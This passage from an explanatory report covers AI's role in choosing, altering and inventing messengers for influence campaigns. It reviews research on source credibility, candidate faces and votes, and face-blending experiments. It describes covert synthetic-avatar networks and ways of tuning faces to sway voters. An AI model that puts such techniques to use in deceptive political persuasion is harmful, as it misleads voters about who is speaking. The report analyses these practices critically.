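# AI and the choice of faces and messengers in influence campaigns

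## What it means to choose a messenger, and how AI enters

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a public believes or how it votes. It may be open, like a candidate's advertising, or covert, like a network of accounts that hide who runs them. Either way, it needs a messenger, the real or invented person the audience sees or hears delivering the message. Campaigns choose messengers with care because audiences respond to the speaker as well as to the words. AI tools can now do some of the choosing and can also create fictional messengers.

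In February 2026, a TikTok account began posting videos with an AI-generated brunette with brown eyes, who spoke from a car in support of President Trump. Over the next 37 videos, the speaker changed six times, gaining blond hair and blue eyes along the way. The New York Times, in *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, could not establish who was behind this and some 300 similar accounts. A Purdue University researcher thought some of them might be adjusting the faces to suit particular audiences, while TikTok attributed the accounts to spammers seeking engagement.

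### Why the speaker matters

Few voters have time to study every question on a ballot, so they rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that stand in for knowledge. One of the easiest is to look at who is speaking. This can work well. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed California voters who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform, and found that badly informed voters with access to a certain kind of widely available shortcut voted much as well-informed ones did. But a shortcut's value depends on the information it carries. A voter who knows which interest group backs a measure can infer something about whom it would help. A hurried voter may also rely on a kind face in the advertisement, which carries no information about the measure.

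The oldest research on the subject concerns source credibility, meaning how able and willing an audience thinks a speaker is to give reliable information. Carl Hovland's group at Yale, which began this work, split credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Later definitions, such as the one in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, add authority and attractiveness. All of these are the audience's perceptions, so someone posing as a doctor can have high source credibility.

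Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic experiment. They gave Yale students short articles on four topics and changed only the source named at the end. For an article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class rated trustworthy, and others saw the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1 percent rated trustworthy. Across the four topics, the percentage of cases in which opinions moved toward the article, minus the percentage in which they moved away, was 23.0 with a trusted source and 6.6 with a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source but accepted more from the trusted ones.

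Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving both at 12 to 14 percent. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. The main analysis covers only 61 students, all of them a captive audience at Yale.

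Later work suggests that the speaker matters most to people who are new to a topic. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 54 sets of data from experiments that compared a credible source with one that was not credible and measured attitudes at least twice. The average gap in attitudes was 0.35 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread) just after the message and 0.21 at the follow-up, typically about two weeks later. Among people who had no prior view of the topic and knew little about it, the gap was much larger, 0.75, but it also faded fastest, to 0.35. Among people who already had a view, it was between 0.24 and 0.33.

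If this carries over to politics, the choice of messenger should matter most for an unknown candidate or an obscure ballot measure, and least in a contest where most voters settled on a party long ago. However, Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments that varied only the speaker's physical attractiveness, so their figures cover reputation and expertise rather than faces. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the more credible source usually persuades better but becomes a liability under some conditions.

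Two other qualities often discussed in messengers are similarity and liking. Many practitioners believe people are most persuaded by others like themselves, so that a young Black woman, for example, would best persuade other young Black women. People do tend to rate those who resemble them as more trustworthy. But in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) analysed eight experiments with 6,139 participants and found that sharing an age, gender or race with the other person did not meaningfully increase persuasion. They think this is because people in a conversation make enough effort to attend to the arguments. Someone half-watching a video in a feed may not, so the finding may not hold for advertising.

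People may go along with a speaker simply because they enjoy or admire that person. In an experiment described by Medical Xpress (2021), people were more willing to share a public health message during the pandemic if they liked its spokesperson. Experts still did better than celebrities or government figures, regardless of how much people liked each of them. The experiment measured willingness to share the message, not belief in it.

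### Picking, altering, inventing

AI can help a campaign choose a real person to front it, alter how a real person looks or sounds, or invent a person.

Picking is the least visible of these because the audience sees only a real person. The Independent Center, an American nonprofit that works with independent voters, set out to elect a handful of independents to the House of Representatives in 2026, and NPR's *An independent effort says AI is the secret to topple two-party power* (2025) described how it looked for candidates. Its strategists used an AI tool to identify 40 seats where an independent might do well. They could then run their data through LinkedIn to find people with the right interests, career and volunteer history, and have the AI search for people who do not promote themselves, such as a volunteer at an event covered by the local paper. The tool also matched people to districts.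 One recruit had planned to run at home until the software pointed to the neighboring district, thirty minutes away. By NPR's account, the tool searched biographies and districts and did not rank faces, though a search that did would be the same kind of operation.

Ads that used AI to alter real people became common in the American midterm campaign of 2026. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. The lines draw on remarks Talarico had made, but the scene never took place, as a notice 20 seconds in made clear. Earlier in the year, PolitiFact (2026) reported, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico reads his real social media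 posts aloud. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found that many candidates also used AI to improve their own image.

*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, counted at least 164 political ads generated or enhanced with AI as of early September, backed by just under $80 million. By late October, Dale Leal reported, the project's estimate had passed 200 ads and $100 million, in a cycle with more than $10 billion in total ad spending. The count includes all kinds of AI visuals, so altered people account for only part of it. The project considers it an undercount because many uses of AI leave no obvious sign.

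Viewers cannot compare an invented messenger with a real person. In a TikTok video from the summer of 2025, a realistic-looking young speaker explained a conspiracy theory about an incinerator to the camera. Two forensic experts told NPR, for *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken from a real creator* (2025), that AI tools appeared to have produced both the face and the voice. Someone had given this new messenger a script copied word for word from a video that another account had posted days earlier. The copy drew more than 200,000 views. Researchers use the term "synthetic spokesperson" for an AI-generated person who delivers a message as if real.

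### Propose, score, test, distribute

Campaigns that choose messengers systematically tend to follow the same cycle. They propose possible speakers, score them on how the intended audience is likely to respond, test the most promising on real people, and distribute the version that does best. They then use the response to inform the next round of proposals.

Proposing and scoring messengers is not new. A party committee does both when it interviews possible candidates, and so does a casting director. Focus groups and variant testing, which means showing different versions of an ad to different audiences and keeping the one that does best, are much older than the internet. But the process used to be slow and expensive. A campaign might film two or three speakers, show the results to a dozen people in a room, and then buy airtime for one of them. If the group disliked the speakers, the campaign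 had to hire someone else and film again.

In choosing a messenger, AI has most sharply cut the cost of proposing possible messengers. Changing a speaker's hair colour used to require a new actor or a new shoot. A co-founder of Doublespeed, a start-up that sells synthetic influencers, told The New York Times that each post from the pro-Trump avatars probably cost between $1 and $3 to make. The company advertises that one person can now do the work of a 30-person team at a tenth of the $40,000 it used to cost. That is a sales claim, and Doublespeed says it turns down political work, but costs have clearly fallen.

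Some firms and researchers now score faces using simulated voters, which are language models prompted to answer as people of a given age, sex, party and so on. A campaign could consult thousands of them in the time it takes to arrange a focus group, but their answers may not resemble those of real voters. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team has studied when parties can rely on AI focus groups. Novelli framed the question as whether the method is "really a microscope". If it is not, a campaign could score thousands of faces without learning how its electorate would respond to them.

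AI also makes testing on real people cheaper, mainly because the materials cost less to produce. Argyle and colleagues (2025) recommend language models to persuasion researchers because the models can produce many variations of an argument in a consistent tone and style. An experimenter can then change one feature and keep the rest constant, which is hard to do with human speakers because they differ from one another in many ways at once. The proposal concerns wording, but the same logic applies to generated faces. Software can in principle change a face's apparent age without changing the script, voice or background.

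Distribution was already largely automatic. An ad delivery system, the platform software that decides which users within the advertiser's target group see an ad, does much of the matching of messengers to audiences, whether or not the advertiser asked for it. Covert campaigns post through their own accounts, and they can run more of them when speakers are cheap to produce. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) warned that automated persuasion could make fringe opinions look popular. It also warned that persuasive power might shift toward whoever can pay for it, since money could replace the staff and volunteers that campaigns now need. The paper was about what might happen, and most of its examples were chatbots.

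Cheaper testing helps a campaign choose a speaker only if it measures the right thing. If the campaign keeps whichever speaker gets the most clicks, that speaker may not be the one who persuades the most people.

### Reading the evidence

Much of the research on faces and votes starts from a correlation, such as better-looking candidates tending to get a larger share of the vote. Their looks may have won them votes, but a correlation can arise without one thing causing the other. A party might send its most polished recruits to the seats it expects to win, or the candidates with the most money might pay for the best photographers. In either case, the better-looking candidates would get more votes even if no voter ever saw a picture of them.

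The standard remedy is random assignment, in which a researcher lets chance decide who sees which version and then compares the results. With enough people, chance spreads other differences, such as party, age and mood, roughly evenly across the groups, so any remaining gap must come from the version or from luck. Statisticians put a range around each estimate to show how much of it could be due to luck. The range shrinks as the number of people grows, so an experiment on 61 students can detect only a large effect.

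Studies usually report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Hovland and Weiss's 23.0 and 6.6 percent are 16.4 percentage points apart. It is also correct that the trusted sources were three and a half times as effective, but that ratio sounds more impressive and gives less information about how many people changed their minds. An ad that raises a candidate's support from 50 to 51 percent has an effect of one point, which can be enough to decide a close race.

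The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in attitude or vote between people who saw it and a randomly chosen group who did not. Hovland and Weiss had no such group and instead compared one messenger with another. They pointed out that without a neutral baseline, nobody could tell whether Oppenheimer had made the message more persuasive or *Pravda* had made it less so. Both comparisons matter when choosing a messenger, because if an ad barely moves anyone, whoever delivers it, a better messenger can't improve it much.

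Most importantly, improving people's impression of a speaker may not change how they vote. It is easy to ask people whether a speaker seems competent, and their answers shift readily. Votes depend on party, habit, the other candidate and whether the person turns out at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a better-chosen face leads ten more viewers in every hundred to call the speaker trustworthy, and that one in ten of those changes their vote as a result. The gain is one percentage point among viewers, or 0.2 points overall if a fifth of the electorate sees the ad, not counting any fading.

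Effects can also disappear outside the laboratory. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?*, a field study of signs urging people in a university residence to take the stairs, found that it made no difference whether the sign cited a medical journal and a doctor or Facebook and a student. Residents may have trusted any sign that the university had approved, or they may not have read the name. Campaigns, unlike laboratory experimenters, cannot make sure that people notice the messenger. As of September 2026, Brumfiel still described the effect of AI ads on turnout as unclear.

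AI could swing votes by choosing messengers only if several conditions hold. Looks have to affect how people judge a speaker or candidate, and those judgements have to affect votes. AI then has to find or make more effective faces than a competent campaign would have chosen anyway. That advantage also has to hold up in real campaigns, where opponents reply, viewers scroll past, and some viewers realise that the speaker is not a person.

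## Election records: do better-looking candidates win?

Candidates' photographs and election results are both public, so researchers can test whether better-looking candidates get more votes without surveying voters. They show pairs of rival candidates to people who have never heard of either, ask which one looks more competent or more attractive, and compare the answers with the official count. In studies from the United States, Finland, Australia, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere, participants have usually picked the winner more often than chance would predict. Showing that the candidates' looks won them votes is harder.

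### Guessing winners from photographs

Most of this research follows the design of *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), by Todorov and colleagues. They showed Princeton students black-and-white head shots of the winner and runner-up in races for the US Congress and asked which person looked more competent. They replaced revealing backgrounds, such as a flag, with plain grey, and left out races with very well-known candidates, including Hillary Clinton and John McCain. If a student recognised either face, they discarded that answer. The resulting measure, facial competence, is how competent a person looks to raters who see only the face. Todorov and colleagues knew of no good evidence that people can read character accurately from faces, so facial competence may have little to do with real ability.

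The candidate whose face more students judged competent won 71.6 percent of 95 Senate races between 2000 and 2004, and 66.8 percent of 600 House races in 2002 and 2004. Chance alone would give about 50 percent. The students rated the 2004 Senate candidates two weeks before the election and picked the winner in 68.8 percent of races, so hindsight cannot explain the result. Candidates with more competent-looking faces also tended to win by larger margins. For the Senate, the correlation was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

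Forty people who saw each pair of faces for one second, and took about another second to answer, picked the winner in 67.6 percent of the Senate races they judged. Ballew and Todorov (2007), in *Predicting Political Elections from Rapid and Unreflective Face Judgments*, found that people judging races for governor did as well after a tenth of a second as when they could look for as long as they liked. People did worse when the researchers told them to think carefully. In another experiment, 64 students judged the 2006 candidates some weeks before election day, and their judgements predicted the winners of 68.6 percent of the governors' races and 72.4 percent of the Senate races.

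Children can also pick election winners from photographs. Antonakis and Dalgas (2009) had Swiss adults and children, some as young as five, play a game based on Odysseus's voyage from Troy to Ithaca. According to Scientific American's *The Look of a Winner*, the players then looked at pairs of photographs of rival candidates in French parliamentary elections and chose who should captain the boat on the return trip. The children's preferred captains had won their elections 71 percent of the time, and the adults did about as well.

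Swiss raters have a further advantage in a study of French politicians. An American student who does not recognise a senator may still have half-noticed the face on the news and mistake familiarity for competence, but raters from another country are much less likely to do so. Lawson and colleagues (2010), in *Looking Like a Winner*, showed the faces of Mexican and Brazilian candidates to people in the United States and India. The Americans and Indians largely agreed about who would make the better official, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.87, and their choices predicted how Mexicans and Brazilians had voted.

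### Which faces win

Researchers agree much less about what raters are responding to. Todorov and colleagues also had students compare Senate candidates on seven traits. Judgements of competence, intelligence and leadership tended to go together and predicted the margin of victory, but judgements of honesty, trustworthiness, charisma and likeability did not. Attractiveness did not improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for competence.

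PsyPost (2020) reported nearly the opposite from a study in which Germans each compared 30 pairs of candidates for the US House. Their judgements of attractiveness predicted vote share, but their judgements of competence and likeability did not. The kind of contest may explain some of the disagreement. In British elections, Mattes and Milazzo (2014) found that attractiveness was the better predictor in marginal constituencies and competence in less competitive ones. Ratings of beauty and competence also overlap, because people tend to credit attractive strangers with other good qualities (the halo effect), and a few dozen races are often too few to separate the two.

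Candidates who look dangerous seem to do worse, at least among men. When researchers asked raters which of two candidates seemed more likely to physically threaten them, the candidates they picked had lost 65 percent of the real races. But most of the early studies looked mainly at races between two men. *Differences in Appearance-Based Trait Inferences for Male and Female Political Candidates* covered 91 state and local races, including races between two women and between a woman and a man, with 128 students as raters. In races between two men, the more competent-looking candidate was 7 percentage points more likely to have won, and attractiveness made little difference. In races between two women, the more attractive candidate was 14 points more likely to have won, and the more competent-looking one was 5 points less likely.

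Women running against men did best when they looked more competent than their opponent, which was associated with a 15-point higher chance of having won. Women who looked more threatening than the man also tended to win, though raters saw the woman as more threatening only 28 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that such women benefit from defying a stereotype. That is a reasonable guess, but only 31 of the races were between a woman and a man, and results elsewhere conflict. Facial competence predicted men's success but not women's in Finland, while in American races for the Senate, the House and governor it predicted women's results at least as well as men's.

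Raters may favour winners partly for their haircuts or suits rather than their faces. In 2023 psychologists tested this with portraits of 48 white male American politicians, the winner and runner-up in each of 24 races. They used modelling software to rebuild each face in three dimensions without hair or clothes, and asked British raters to score the results on a seven-point scale. In the original portraits, winners scored 4.52 for competence and runners-up 4.32. With the rebuilt faces, winners scored 4.04 and runners-up 3.93, about half the original gap.

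In the same experiments, the average rater correctly guessed the winner 56.8 percent of the time from the portraits and 55.7 percent from the rebuilt faces, only slightly better than chance. The 70 percent figures in other studies come from combining the answers of dozens of raters, whose individual mistakes partly cancel out.

The psychologists then altered the rebuilt faces. When they made the winners more masculine and the runners-up more feminine, raters picked the winner 59.3 percent of the time. When they did the reverse, the figure fell to 51.2 percent, no better than chance. Fairly simple software could thus strengthen or cancel the first impression that separated winners from runners-up. But the raters were guessing who had won, so the study did not test whether altered faces change votes.

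Landwehr and Wänke (2023), in *Face-to-face*, went furthest in measuring faces instead of relying on impressions of them. They measured 17 features, such as nose length and forehead height, in 40 photographs of strangers and asked 27 people how readily they would elect each person to an important office. Mouth width, eye shape and eyebrow thickness were linked to the answers. With 17 features tested, about one would probably show a link by chance, so the researchers tested the three again by altering photographs and asking 396 people whom they would vote for. Wide mouths, eyes that were tall for their width and thin eyebrows all helped.

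They then measured these three features in photographs of 1,458 candidates in Germany's 2009 federal election, in which voters choose a local representative and parties put the candidates' faces on billboards. Mouth width and eye shape again went with more votes, but eyebrows no longer made a clear difference. A candidate one standard deviation better than average on all three features could expect about one extra percentage point of the vote. Wearing a tie went with 1.6 extra points and already holding the seat with 10.6, and party made a bigger difference still. Landwehr and Wänke warn against over-interpreting their results. They gathered the photographs in 2012, some from the parliament's website, although they say most dated from around the election. A broad smile in an official portrait would also make the mouth measure wider.

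A campaign that wanted software to rank possible candidates by photograph would therefore have to decide what the software should look for. The election records support different choices for men and women, for safe and marginal seats, and for different groups of raters.

### Better-looking candidates in winnable seats

Suppose an incumbent won the last election by 30 points. People with good careers have little reason to spend a year on a campaign they will probably lose, so the opposing party may have to settle for whoever volunteers. If the incumbent won by only three points, the party has a real chance and can attract a successful lawyer or a popular mayor. Successful people may look more polished, either because they can afford to or because their looks helped them succeed. Party leaders may also prefer candidates who look polished.

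Strangers shown photographs of the candidates would pick winners well above chance across many such races, even if the faces won no votes. The incumbent in the safe seat looks better than the volunteer and wins easily, while the good-looking challenger in the close seat wins or narrowly loses.

In *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes* (2009), Atkinson, Enos and Hill tried to measure how much of the pattern comes about this way. They obtained scores for how competent the faces of 972 congressional candidates looked, all men, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rational Voters* (2020). The candidates ran in the 2004 House elections and the Senate elections from 1990 to 2006. In more competitive races, the party that did not hold the seat tended to run candidates with higher-scoring faces, as the objection predicts.

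The researchers then combined the scores with surveys of individual voters. They compared voters who had the same party loyalties and whose races were similarly competitive, based on expert forecasts made at least a year before the election. Forecasts that early mostly reflect the seat, because it is often unclear who will run. These adjustments let the researchers estimate the effect of the face itself. For challengers in Senate races, it was about 4 points among independent voters and 1 to 3 points among voters loyal to a party. The challenger's face did not decide the outcome of any of the 99 Senate elections. The journal published a corrigendum in 2010, and the paper's abstract still gives these figures.

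Enos, one of the three researchers, later wrote that looks have close to zero effect on winning after accounting for where good-looking people run. That fits the 99 Senate elections, but counting wins can miss an effect of two or three points because most Senate races are not that close. An effect of that size could still change the result in the few that are.

Enos also objects to explanations that psychologists build on the raw pattern. *Beauty at the Ballot Box*, for example, found that attractive candidates were more likely to win in congressional districts with more disease, and explained this by an evolved preference for healthy-looking leaders. Enos points out that such districts also tend to be poorer, less educated and less competitive, so they may contain more voters who know little about the candidates and therefore go by appearance. Laboratory experiments by the same researchers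 did support the idea that worry about disease makes good looks more appealing, but they do not show that this worry changes who wins a district.

One good reply to the selection argument is that adjusting for expert forecasts may remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Experts sometimes know a year ahead who the challenger will be, and an impressive challenger may lead them to call the race competitive. The estimates of 1 to 4 points could then be too low.

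*Looking the Part* (Lenz and Lawson, 2011) lists other evidence from contests where parties cannot assign candidates to winnable seats. In Finland, candidates of the same party compete against each other in the same district, and the better-looking ones still do better. Looks also predict results in elections without party labels. In one British example, elections to urban development boards, the ballot paper carried photographs and voters knew little else about the candidates. The candidates who looked best to raters had close to a 90 percent chance of winning, against 10 percent for their less appealing rivals. The link also holds when professional photographers take all the pictures in a standard format, so it does not depend on richer candidates buying better portraits.

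These checks rule out the simplest version of the selection argument, but not the possibility that better-looking candidates are also more confident speakers or have more energetic supporters, since they would have those advantages in any kind of contest.

### Voters who watch a lot and know little

Lenz and Lawson approached the problem by comparing voters. If people use faces as a shortcut for judging candidates, the effect should be strongest among those who see candidates often and know little else about them. If good-looking candidates win because they work harder or raise more money, there is no obvious reason for the effect to be concentrated in that group.

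Lenz and Lawson used a large American survey from 2006 that asked people how they planned to vote, tested their political knowledge and recorded how many television programmes they had watched in the past week. The analysis of governors' races included about 10,000 respondents, and the Senate analysis included a similar number. They matched the survey answers to ratings that Ballew and Todorov had collected for 35 governors' races and 29 Senate races. They measured a candidate's "appearance advantage" as the share of raters who thought that candidate looked more competent than the opponent.

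A ten-point rise in a candidate's appearance advantage went with 4.8 percent more support among the least informed people who watched the most television, according to International Business Times' *Less Informed Voters Care More About Politician Looks*. MIT News put the gain at about 1 percent among equally uninformed people who watched little television. The size of the gain depends on the statistical model. After Lenz and Lawson controlled for party, ideology and opinions of President Bush and the Iraq war, the gain among uninformed heavy viewers was about 2.2 points in governors' races and 3.7 in Senate races. Among uninformed light viewers, it was 0.2 points in governors' races and 2.0 in Senate races.

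This is the best evidence from election-season data that seeing the face matters, but it has weaknesses. In the same Senate model, television increased the effect about as much among the best-informed people as among the least informed. The heuristic explanation does not predict this, although the best informed started from an effect of roughly zero. Respondents also chose how much television to watch, and heavy viewers may differ from light ones in ways the survey did not record.

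### What a 70 percent hit rate means

Facial competence picks the winner 70 percent of the time, but this does not mean that faces decide most elections. If the better-looking candidate's face is worth one point of the vote in each of 100 two-candidate races, that candidate gains a point and the opponent loses one, so the gap between them moves by two points. The face can change the result only where the better-looking candidate would otherwise have lost by less than two points. If there are three such races, faces decide three of the 100.

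If parties placed their candidates at random, the better-looking candidate would win 50 of 100 races if looks had no effect and 53 if they were worth a point. If parties ran their better-looking candidates in winnable races, those figures might be 70 and 73.

| Races won by the better-looking candidate, out of 100 | Face worth nothing | Face worth one point |
|---|---|---|
| Parties place candidates at random | 50 | 53 |
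| Parties run better-looking candidates in winnable seats | 70 | 73 |

The hit rate can therefore be 70 percent when faces have no effect and 53 percent when they do. The figures in the table are invented, but the one-point effect is about what Landwehr and Wänke estimated for their three features and is at the lower end of the range Atkinson and colleagues found for Senate challengers.

The distinction affects what a campaign could gain from AI. If good-looking candidates do well because they also tend to be capable and well connected, software that ranked recruits by photograph might find some strong candidates, though looking at their careers would probably work better. Retouching a weak candidate's face wouldn't change those qualities, so it would help only if voters respond to the face itself. Testing this requires an experiment, such as printing candidates' photographs on the ballots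 of randomly chosen voters.

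## Experiments with voters: changing the face, sex, race or class of a candidate

### Photographs on the ballot

American ballots usually list candidates' names without pictures. In 2012, political scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the effect of adding them. Just before California's June primary, and again in the weeks before the November general election, they surveyed voters and gave them ballots for races in their own districts. They randomly assigned each voter a ballot with or without the candidates' photographs. They also measured each candidate's appearance advantage to see whether better-looking candidates did better on ballots with photographs.

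In both elections, voters with photographs on their ballots were more likely to choose better-looking candidates. In the US House primaries, they were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the best-looking candidate in their district than voters without photographs.

This experiment deals with most of the objections to election records. A candidate with more money, more press coverage or an easier seat has those advantages on both versions of the ballot, so they cannot explain a gap between the two. *Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks* (Herrmann and Shikano, 2020) points out another possible explanation for the television pattern Lenz and Lawson found. Studies in Israel and the United States found that attractive politicians appear on television more often, so heavy viewers may have learned more about them. In California, both groups of voters had been exposed to the same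 coverage. IZA World of Labor's review of the field, *How do candidates' looks affect their election chances*, therefore treats the ballot experiment as stronger evidence that looks affect votes than the television study.

In the general election, the photographs appeared to have no effect on voters who knew a lot about politics, while those who knew little leaned toward the better-looking candidate. In the primaries, photographs influenced even well-informed voters and strong partisans.

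The difference probably comes from how much a voter can learn from the rest of the ballot. In a general election, the choice is usually between a Democrat and a Republican, and someone who follows politics already has a reason to prefer one of them. In a primary, several candidates may belong to the voter's own party, so the party label doesn't help the voter choose between them. Knowing a lot about Congress also helps little in choosing between three Democrats who have never served in it.

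The experiment shows that faces can move votes, but the 10-point figure probably overstates how many they move in an ordinary American election. The ballots were part of a survey and did not count, and participants could see the photographs as they chose, whereas the official ballots in these races had none.

Voters can also see a candidate's sex in a photograph and usually guess their race, and only three of the 14 primaries had candidates of the same sex and race. The researchers adjusted for this statistically in the primaries and compared matched candidates in the general election. They did not alter the photographs, because that would have made the ballots less realistic, so they could not say which features voters responded to. Unpublished work by one of the researchers found that competent-looking incumbents are no more effective in Congress than others, which suggests that these voters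 were not picking up a useful signal.

*Facing the Voters* (Johns and Shephard, 2011) tested how candidates' photographs affect British voters in invented elections. Participants saw the photographs on campaign materials, and some also saw them on the ballot paper. The candidates' appearance had a significant effect on votes only when the photographs were on the ballot paper. If that holds more widely, voters may forget a face on a leaflet, or give more weight to other things, by the time they mark the ballot.

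German elections allow a test outside the survey setting. Ballot papers carry no pictures, but posters with the local candidates' faces hang on nearly every main street for weeks. Herrmann and Shikano had American raters score about 1,000 candidates from the 2009 federal election and combined the scores with a survey of German voters. The most attractive candidates received about 1.2 percentage points more of the vote than the least attractive. Attractiveness was related to people's choices only among candidates whose posters they remembered seeing. The researchers call this evidence tentative because some of the differences could be due to chance. People may also be more likely to remember the poster of a candidate they already liked.

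Candidates' looks had a good chance of mattering in the German vote. Most voters there cannot name a single local candidate, and a separate party vote largely determines the make-up of parliament, so voters give up little by choosing a local candidate for their looks. Under these conditions, an advantage of 1.2 points between the extremes is small.

### Faces, voices and facts

In video, a messenger also has a voice, and *Looks and Sounds Like a Winner* (2017) tested the effects of both face and voice. Volunteers first rated how competent members of the US House looked. The experiment then paired the most and least competent-looking faces with recordings of either lower-pitched voices, which listeners tend to hear as competent, or higher-pitched ones. A separate group voted on random pairs of these simulated candidates. A competent-looking face and a competent-sounding voice both won votes,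 but the face had nearly three times the effect.

That ratio depends on the materials. The faces came from the two ends of the scale, so the visual contrast was about as strong as it can be with real politicians. A wider gap between the voices might have narrowed the difference. In another study, of student elections, people judged candidates by face and voice together, and only perceived trustworthiness was significantly related to winning. Competence may matter less when the office is minor and the candidates are fellow students.

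People rely less on looks when they have facts about the candidates. In one experiment using candidates from the 2008 House elections, 1,200 people saw only photographs and tended to choose the better-looking candidate. Another 1,200 also read a detailed description of each candidate's political and professional record, and tended to choose the more competent one.

*A Face Fit for Office* describes a more realistic test, since following a campaign is harder than reading a tidy description. In 2012, 449 Americans took part in a simulated presidential primary that lasted about 11 minutes. They could look up as much or as little as they liked about each candidate, from policy positions to family and education. One candidate was randomly either a man or a woman and looked either competent or incompetent, as judged beforehand by 148 students. The opponent was always a white man with the opposite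 kind of face.

Appearance had little effect overall. Looking competent improved a candidate's rating, relative to the opponent, by about 0.06 points on a four-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Appearance mattered more for women. Participants rated competent-looking women as the most competent candidates of all, and they felt more warmly toward women, but not men, who looked competent. Looking up more information seemed to help participants get past their first impressions. Appearance did not directly change votes, though it may have done so indirectly through the competence ratings.

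The simulated primary left out party labels, because both candidates belonged to the same party. Participants then took part in a simulated general election between a Democrat and a Republican, with information that gave strong clues about each candidate's competence. There, how competent a woman looked did not affect how participants judged her, although Republicans may have been somewhat less likely to vote for women who looked incompetent. The contrast with the primary fits the California result, in which photographs mattered most where voters could not choose by party.

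Looking competent helps candidates more with higher-class voters, according to PsyPost's *Higher social class voters prioritize competence and rely more on facial cues*. This seems to conflict with the idea that only uninformed people vote by appearance, since better-off people tend to know more about politics. Both could be true if wealthier voters care more about competence and judge it by faces when they have no better information.

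### Candidates who look like the voter

A campaign could in principle show each voter a slightly different face. Bailenson, Iyengar, Yee and Collins (2008) tried this in three experiments. Participants supplied photographs of themselves. Software blended each participant's face into a photograph of one candidate and a stranger's face into a photograph of a rival, and the participant then saw both. The politicians still looked like themselves after the blending. According to a press release from Stanford, where Bailenson and Iyengar worked, the blending influenced participants without their noticing it.

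In the first experiment, a national sample saw Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who were running for governor of Florida in 2006 and whom few people outside the state would have recognised. Participants clearly preferred the candidate whose face had been blended with their own. The second experiment, a week before the 2004 presidential election, used George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong partisans did not respond to the blending, but independents and people with weak party ties favoured the candidate who shared their features.

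The third experiment compared facial similarity with other reasons for choosing a candidate, using eight possible candidates for president in 2008. Some were famous, such as Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani, and others were much less so, such as Evan Bayh and Robert Ehrlich. Agreement on party and policy mattered far more than facial similarity, which helped only the less familiar politicians. In-Mind's *The Surprising Effect of Facial Appearance on Political Decision-Making* gives the example of Nicolas Sarkozy. French voters would already have a settled impression of their president, so resemblance could influence only what they thought of an unknown opponent.

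In Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, a political scientist reviewed the face-blending experiments and described the effects as moderate and largest in the Florida experiment. He took them as evidence that appearance has limited influence. A presidential campaign spends hundreds of millions of dollars making its candidate familiar, and familiarity made the blending stop working.

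The closest thing to a repetition did not find the same effect. At a 2018 conference, privacy researchers reported an experiment with 495 people, using high-quality photographs taken in a laboratory. Participants rated a face blended with their own at 4.59 for trustworthiness and a face blended with someone else's at 4.46, a gap that could easily be chance. They did not find the face blended with their own more attractive or knowledgeable either. They liked it slightly more, and that difference was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, but one such result among six ratings is not surprising. The researchers suggested several possible explanations, including the blending method and the sample size.

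The repetition did not involve elections, so it does not directly contradict the 2008 study. But it tested the same basic idea, that people warm to a face blended with their own, and the effect should have been easier to find with faces not tied to any party or policy. Until someone repeats the experiment with real candidates, the original result is weak support for the claim that campaigns could win votes by personalising faces.

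Voters may find a candidate's resemblance to other politicians easier to use. *Resemblance and Discrimination in Elections* used face-comparison software on white male legislators and found that voters who do not know candidates' parties choose the ones who look most like their own party's elected politicians. The effect was stronger for Republicans, who look more alike than Democrats do, even after accounting for sex and race. British Conservative MPs also look more alike than Labour MPs do, and Conservative voters in a survey experiment favored candidates who looked like typical Conservative MPs.

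Good looks may serve as a clue to a candidate's party. IZA World of Labor describes an experiment that paired 100 Finnish politicians of the left with 100 of the right, matched for age and sex. Forty-one people from outside Finland chose between the two in each pair from photographs alone. The right-wing politicians, who were better looking on average, won 66 percent of the votes from people who opposed more redistribution and 57 percent from people who favoured it. Some left-leaning participants therefore voted for right-wing politicians without knowing it, and a party label would have prevented most of those mistakes.

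### How a candidate-choice experiment works

Researchers who want to know how much a candidate's sex, race or class matters often leave out the face and describe the candidate in words. In a candidate-choice experiment, people choose between invented candidates whose traits a computer assigns at random. A respondent might see a table like this one:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | Man |
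| Age | 38 | 61 |
| Race | Black | White |
| Job before politics | Warehouse worker | Lawyer |
| Political experience | None | Two terms on the city council |
| Income tax | Raise it for high earners | Leave it as it is |
| Party | Democrat | Republican |

The respondent says which candidate they would vote for and then sees another pair with newly drawn traits. With 1,000 respondents and five pairs each, the researchers collect judgements of 10,000 invented candidates.

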